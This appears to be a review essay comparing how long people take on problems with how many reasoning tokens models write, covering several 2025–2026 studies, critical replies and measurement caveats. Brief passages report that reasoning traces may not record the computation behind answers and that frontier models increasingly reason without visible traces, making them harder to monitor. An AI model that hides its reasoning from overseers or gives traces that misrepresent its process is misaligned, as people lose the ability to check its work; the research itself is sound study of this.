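In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, from simple sums to puzzles with coloured grids. According to *The cost of thinking*, from MIT News, they timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on how much work it does. The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer.

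Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between people's response times and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind. The correlation between the averages for the seven kinds of problem was 0.97. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and anyone would expect a grid puzzle to take longer than a sum. The 0.57 is harder to explain away, and it means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times among problems of the same kind.

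Some of that could come from question length, since people need more time to read longer questions. Arthur's *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on choosing between possible explanations, and found a correlation of 0.669 between question length and people's response times. Arthur therefore removed the part of both response times and model token counts that question length could predict, and the two were still correlated.

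### Objections and replies

The journal that published de Varda's study later printed three critical letters, each with a reply.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if models write more because a problem needs more work, cutting the reasoning trace should make their answers worse. They tested this on six of the seven tasks with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using settings from no trace to high effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the models simply reproduce this pattern.

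De Varda and colleagues replied that the traces are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes a problem complex. Hu and Wang tested the second claim with two OpenAI models, using sums that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether they involved carrying. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which suggests that they respond to more than the broad type of problem. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the 48 are really 16 comparisons, each repeated at three effort settings that barely changed the length of the traces for sums.

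Imitation is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu and others of models trained only to copy the reasoning traces of stronger models, which had learned by reinforcement. The average correlation between trace length and people's response times was 0.64 for the stronger models and 0.34 for the copies.

Vankov's result matters for deciding when to stop reasoning, whether or not models resemble people. If a model does as well without its reasoning trace, the computation in the trace didn't help on those problems, even though the model had learned to write it.

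Hu objected in a letter that a trace may be a kind of performance that influences the text that follows without recording the computation that produces the answer. Some evidence for this comes from a study of open models, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), in which 30 to 60 per cent of the "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can be an unreliable account of how a model reached its answer and still be longer for problems that people find harder.

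The third critic, Marin Dujmović, compared a bird and a car to argue that two things can behave alike without working alike. Both would presumably take longer to cover forty miles than ten. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their result does not show a shared mechanism, but thought the match was still worth explaining.

These replies support a narrower finding. Reasoning models tend to write more about the problems that people spend longer on, but this doesn't show that either models or people would benefit from the extra effort, or that the same thing makes them stop.

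### A task with no correct answer

Nearly all of de Varda's problems had answers that software could check, and developers train models on such problems. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task whose answers software could not check. Each of 1,854 Americans judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The posts varied in topic, the slur they contained (if any), the poster's apparent race and gender, and the replies and likes they had received. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

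Davidson took his prediction from Simon's work on satisficing. If one post contains a racist slur and the other only a mild insult, a participant can choose based on that difference alone. If both contain the same slur, she has to look for another difference, which should take longer.

When the two posts were equally offensive in this sense, people took 31 per cent longer and the models wrote between 51 per cent more (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306 per cent more (Qwen 3.5 9B). Davidson set the difficulty in advance by assigning the slurs at random, and the posts were all about the same length, so question length is not a good explanation for these increases.

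Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also fit the prediction. Three raters coded 200 of them and found that the posts' topic appeared in 95 per cent of summaries when the slurs were the same and 78 per cent when they differed. Likes and replies also appeared more often when the slurs were the same. The summaries may not show what decided each case, but they changed as one would expect if the slurs no longer offered an easy way to choose.

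The match between people and models was weak for single decisions and strong for groups of similar ones:

| Decisions averaged together | Number of groups | Correlation, across the six models | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15 to 0.19 | not known |
| Same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
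| Same slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last column estimates how well anything could predict the human averages, given how noisy they are. One person's time on one pair depends on reading speed and interruptions, and averaging removes much of this variation. But averaging alone doesn't produce the high figures. When Davidson put the decisions into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

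So a long trace is a good sign that people find a type of case hard, but a poor guide to how long a particular person will spend on a particular case. Davidson suggests using trace length to pick out cases for human review, and the models' choices give this some support. Depending on the model, they matched the human participant's choice in 75 to 95 per cent of the pairs with the shortest traces and 51 to 63 per cent of those with the longest, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Because the pairs have no correct answers, we can't tell from these data whether longer reasoning led to better choices.

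### Noticing difficulty and deciding to persist

Han-yu Wang (2026, not Hu's co-author), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that the correlations above mix recognizing that a problem is hard with deciding how long to work on it. Two people can find the same puzzle hard, yet one gives up after a minute and the other works at it for ten. Similarly, a model could rank problems by difficulty much as people do and still have quite different habits about when to quit.

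To separate the two, Wang reanalyzed the data from de Varda's study, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Averaging each group across problems would be misleading. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle that takes everyone one minute, and nine solve it. Ten more try a hard one that takes everyone five minutes, and one solves it. The successes would average 1.4 minutes and the failures 4.6, even though success and failure took the same time on each puzzle.

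The main test used the coloured-grid puzzles, known as H-ARC. The solver sees examples of how one grid turns into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The second task, INTUIT, asks for physical and social judgments about short stories. The third, which Wang calls Cortes, asks questions about how things relate to each other. The percentages below are converted from Wang's estimates for people and models separately:

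| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful traces, compared with failed ones | Difference when fitted together (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

For the last column, Wang analysed people and models together, with the same adjustment for each problem's difficulty. A difference of −0.66 means that the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for the models as for people. All three differences are statistically significant, though the human figure for INTUIT is not significant on its own.

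The difference is largest on Cortes, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer than unsuccessful ones in both. The models' result changed direction only in the joint analysis, which covered the 58 problems that both groups had attempted. That analysis estimated difficulty mostly from the much larger human sample. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few unusual traces could have a large effect.

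There were few successes on the grid puzzles, where one model, QwQ-32B, failed 380 of the 400. A more serious limit is that the data contain only one attempt per model per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle was unusually hard for DeepSeek-R1, it might write more than usual and fail, while another model solved it quickly. That would produce the pattern in the table even if no model would write more on its failed attempts at a puzzle than on its successful ones. The human data don't identify participants, so careful people may have taken longer and solved more. Neither possibility eliminates the difference between people and models, but both make it harder to interpret as a difference in when they decide to stop.

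People's edits to the grids give some support to the idea that many gave up. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people tried very little before submitting a wrong answer, and others worked hard and still failed. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the link between success and time fell by about half.

### Whether long failures are a mistake

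A solver with a sensible stopping rule can have long failures, so long failures don't by themselves show that models are worse than people at knowing when to quit. Suppose that every 1,000 tokens gives a model a 20 per cent chance of finding a solution it can check, and it stops when it finds one or reaches 10,000 tokens. It will solve 89 per cent of the problems, using about 3,800 tokens on average for each one it solves, and every failure will take the full 10,000. If the model reaches the last 1,000 tokens, they are as likely to produce a solution as the first 1,000 were, so they are equally worth generating.

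When people fail quickly, they may be making the opposite mistake and giving up too soon. Someone who drops a puzzle after a minute may have judged correctly that she would never solve it, or she may have been two minutes from the answer.

The content of the traces is more worrying than their length. Comparing traces of similar length, Wang found that failed ones had more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" on the grid puzzles, and more repeated phrases on Cortes. Marjanovic et al. (2026), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to framings of a problem that it has already explored, which makes it harder to find new ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on working out what other people believe, and found that errors on the hardest set of questions clustered among extremely long responses. *How AI agents search* reports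 that correct answers usually came with shorter and less repetitive traces, but the differences were generally small and some agents did not show them.

A person who notices that she is repeating the same thoughts can take that as a reason to stop, whereas a model can write "wait" many times without becoming more likely to end its trace. In the exams with a shared token budget, models also seemed to keep reasoning about a question once they had started it.

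Wang offers two explanations in terms of the value of computation. Training may lead models to keep reasoning as if another step were likely to help when it isn't. Or the expected gain from another step may be the same for people and models but weighted differently. A participant has other things she could be doing, which she feels as effort according to the opportunity-cost account of fatigue. A model has only the length penalty, if any, that its developer included in training, and some training may even have rewarded features of long answers.

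Wang proposes an experiment to help decide between them. Researchers would give the same model the same problem many times, assign each run a random token budget, and record the model's accuracy at each budget. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the long failures would be a side effect of a policy that works. If it levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra reasoning would be wasted. Vankov and colleagues ran a rough version of this test, and accuracy had already levelled off on most of their tasks.

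### What seconds and tokens leave out

The percentages in Davidson's study are hard to compare because people's response times include reading the question and clicking on an answer. Suppose someone spends ten seconds reading two posts and clicking, and four seconds weighing them up. If a harder pair doubles the weighing to eight seconds, the total rises from 14 seconds to 18, an increase of 29 per cent. The length of a model's trace excludes the tokens of the question, so if its reasoning doubled, the measured increase would be 100 per cent. Davidson mentions that the models may have been overthinking, but this difference in measurement could partly explain his figures of 31 per cent for people and 51 to 306 per cent for models.

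Researchers can reduce the problem by timing the stages separately. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants read a prompt and then pressed the space bar to reveal two possible answers, which gave one time for reading and another for choosing. But people can start thinking while they read.

Counting tokens has the opposite weakness, because it misses any reasoning a model doesn't write down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Most of the matched comparisons used models from 2025 or small open models. A newer model might write two lines about a problem that takes people ten minutes, and a researcher who counted tokens would wrongly infer that the problem was easy for it. Token counts can also overstate the work if a third or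 more of the steps make no difference to the answer.

A longer trace also doesn't always mean a harder question. In the implicit association test, people respond more slowly when they have to sort words or pictures in a way that goes against a common stereotype. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, gave models a version of the test and found that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also used more tokens on pairings that went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse for race and gender. If a model wrote more about a son giving up his career for his father than about a daughter doing so, the extra tokens might reflect a learned association rather than a harder question.

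Trace length may also follow disagreement more closely than effort. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared traces with people's ratings of how likely various things were. The best correlation between trace length and how much people disagreed was 0.50, while the best with how long they took was 0.25. A long trace on a moral question might therefore mainly indicate that people disagree about it, rather than that it deserves more thought. Some controversial questions do deserve more thought, but a person may answer one in seconds because she settled her view years ago.

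### Persistence on open questions of value

Davidson's study is the closest of these to moral judgment, but it still differs from the radiologist's problem. Participants used a written policy to judge which of two posts broke the rule, and did not have to decide what the rule should be. Half of their decisions took less than about 11 seconds.

Nobody seems to have compared how long people and models persist with open questions of value. Wang's method would not work for such questions because it depends on sorting attempts into successes and failures. A forced choice also hides whether someone would have given up without deciding. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models expressed indecision about moral dilemmas much less often than people did. But in Hosseini and colleagues' later study, most models preferred to allocate the kidney at random, so the difference between people and models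 may depend on which models researchers test or how they word the options.

A matched study could still measure what people and models gain by thinking past the point where they are ready to answer. Researchers could give both the radiologist's question, let them think until they were ready, and then ask a randomly chosen half to continue for as long again. They would record how often the answer changed or a new consideration came up. If people who continued often found something important and models rarely did, that would suggest that people had stopped too soon, or that the models had nothing left to find without new information. The second period for people would have to include some sleep and a chance to talk to someone, because that is how they usually continue with such a question.
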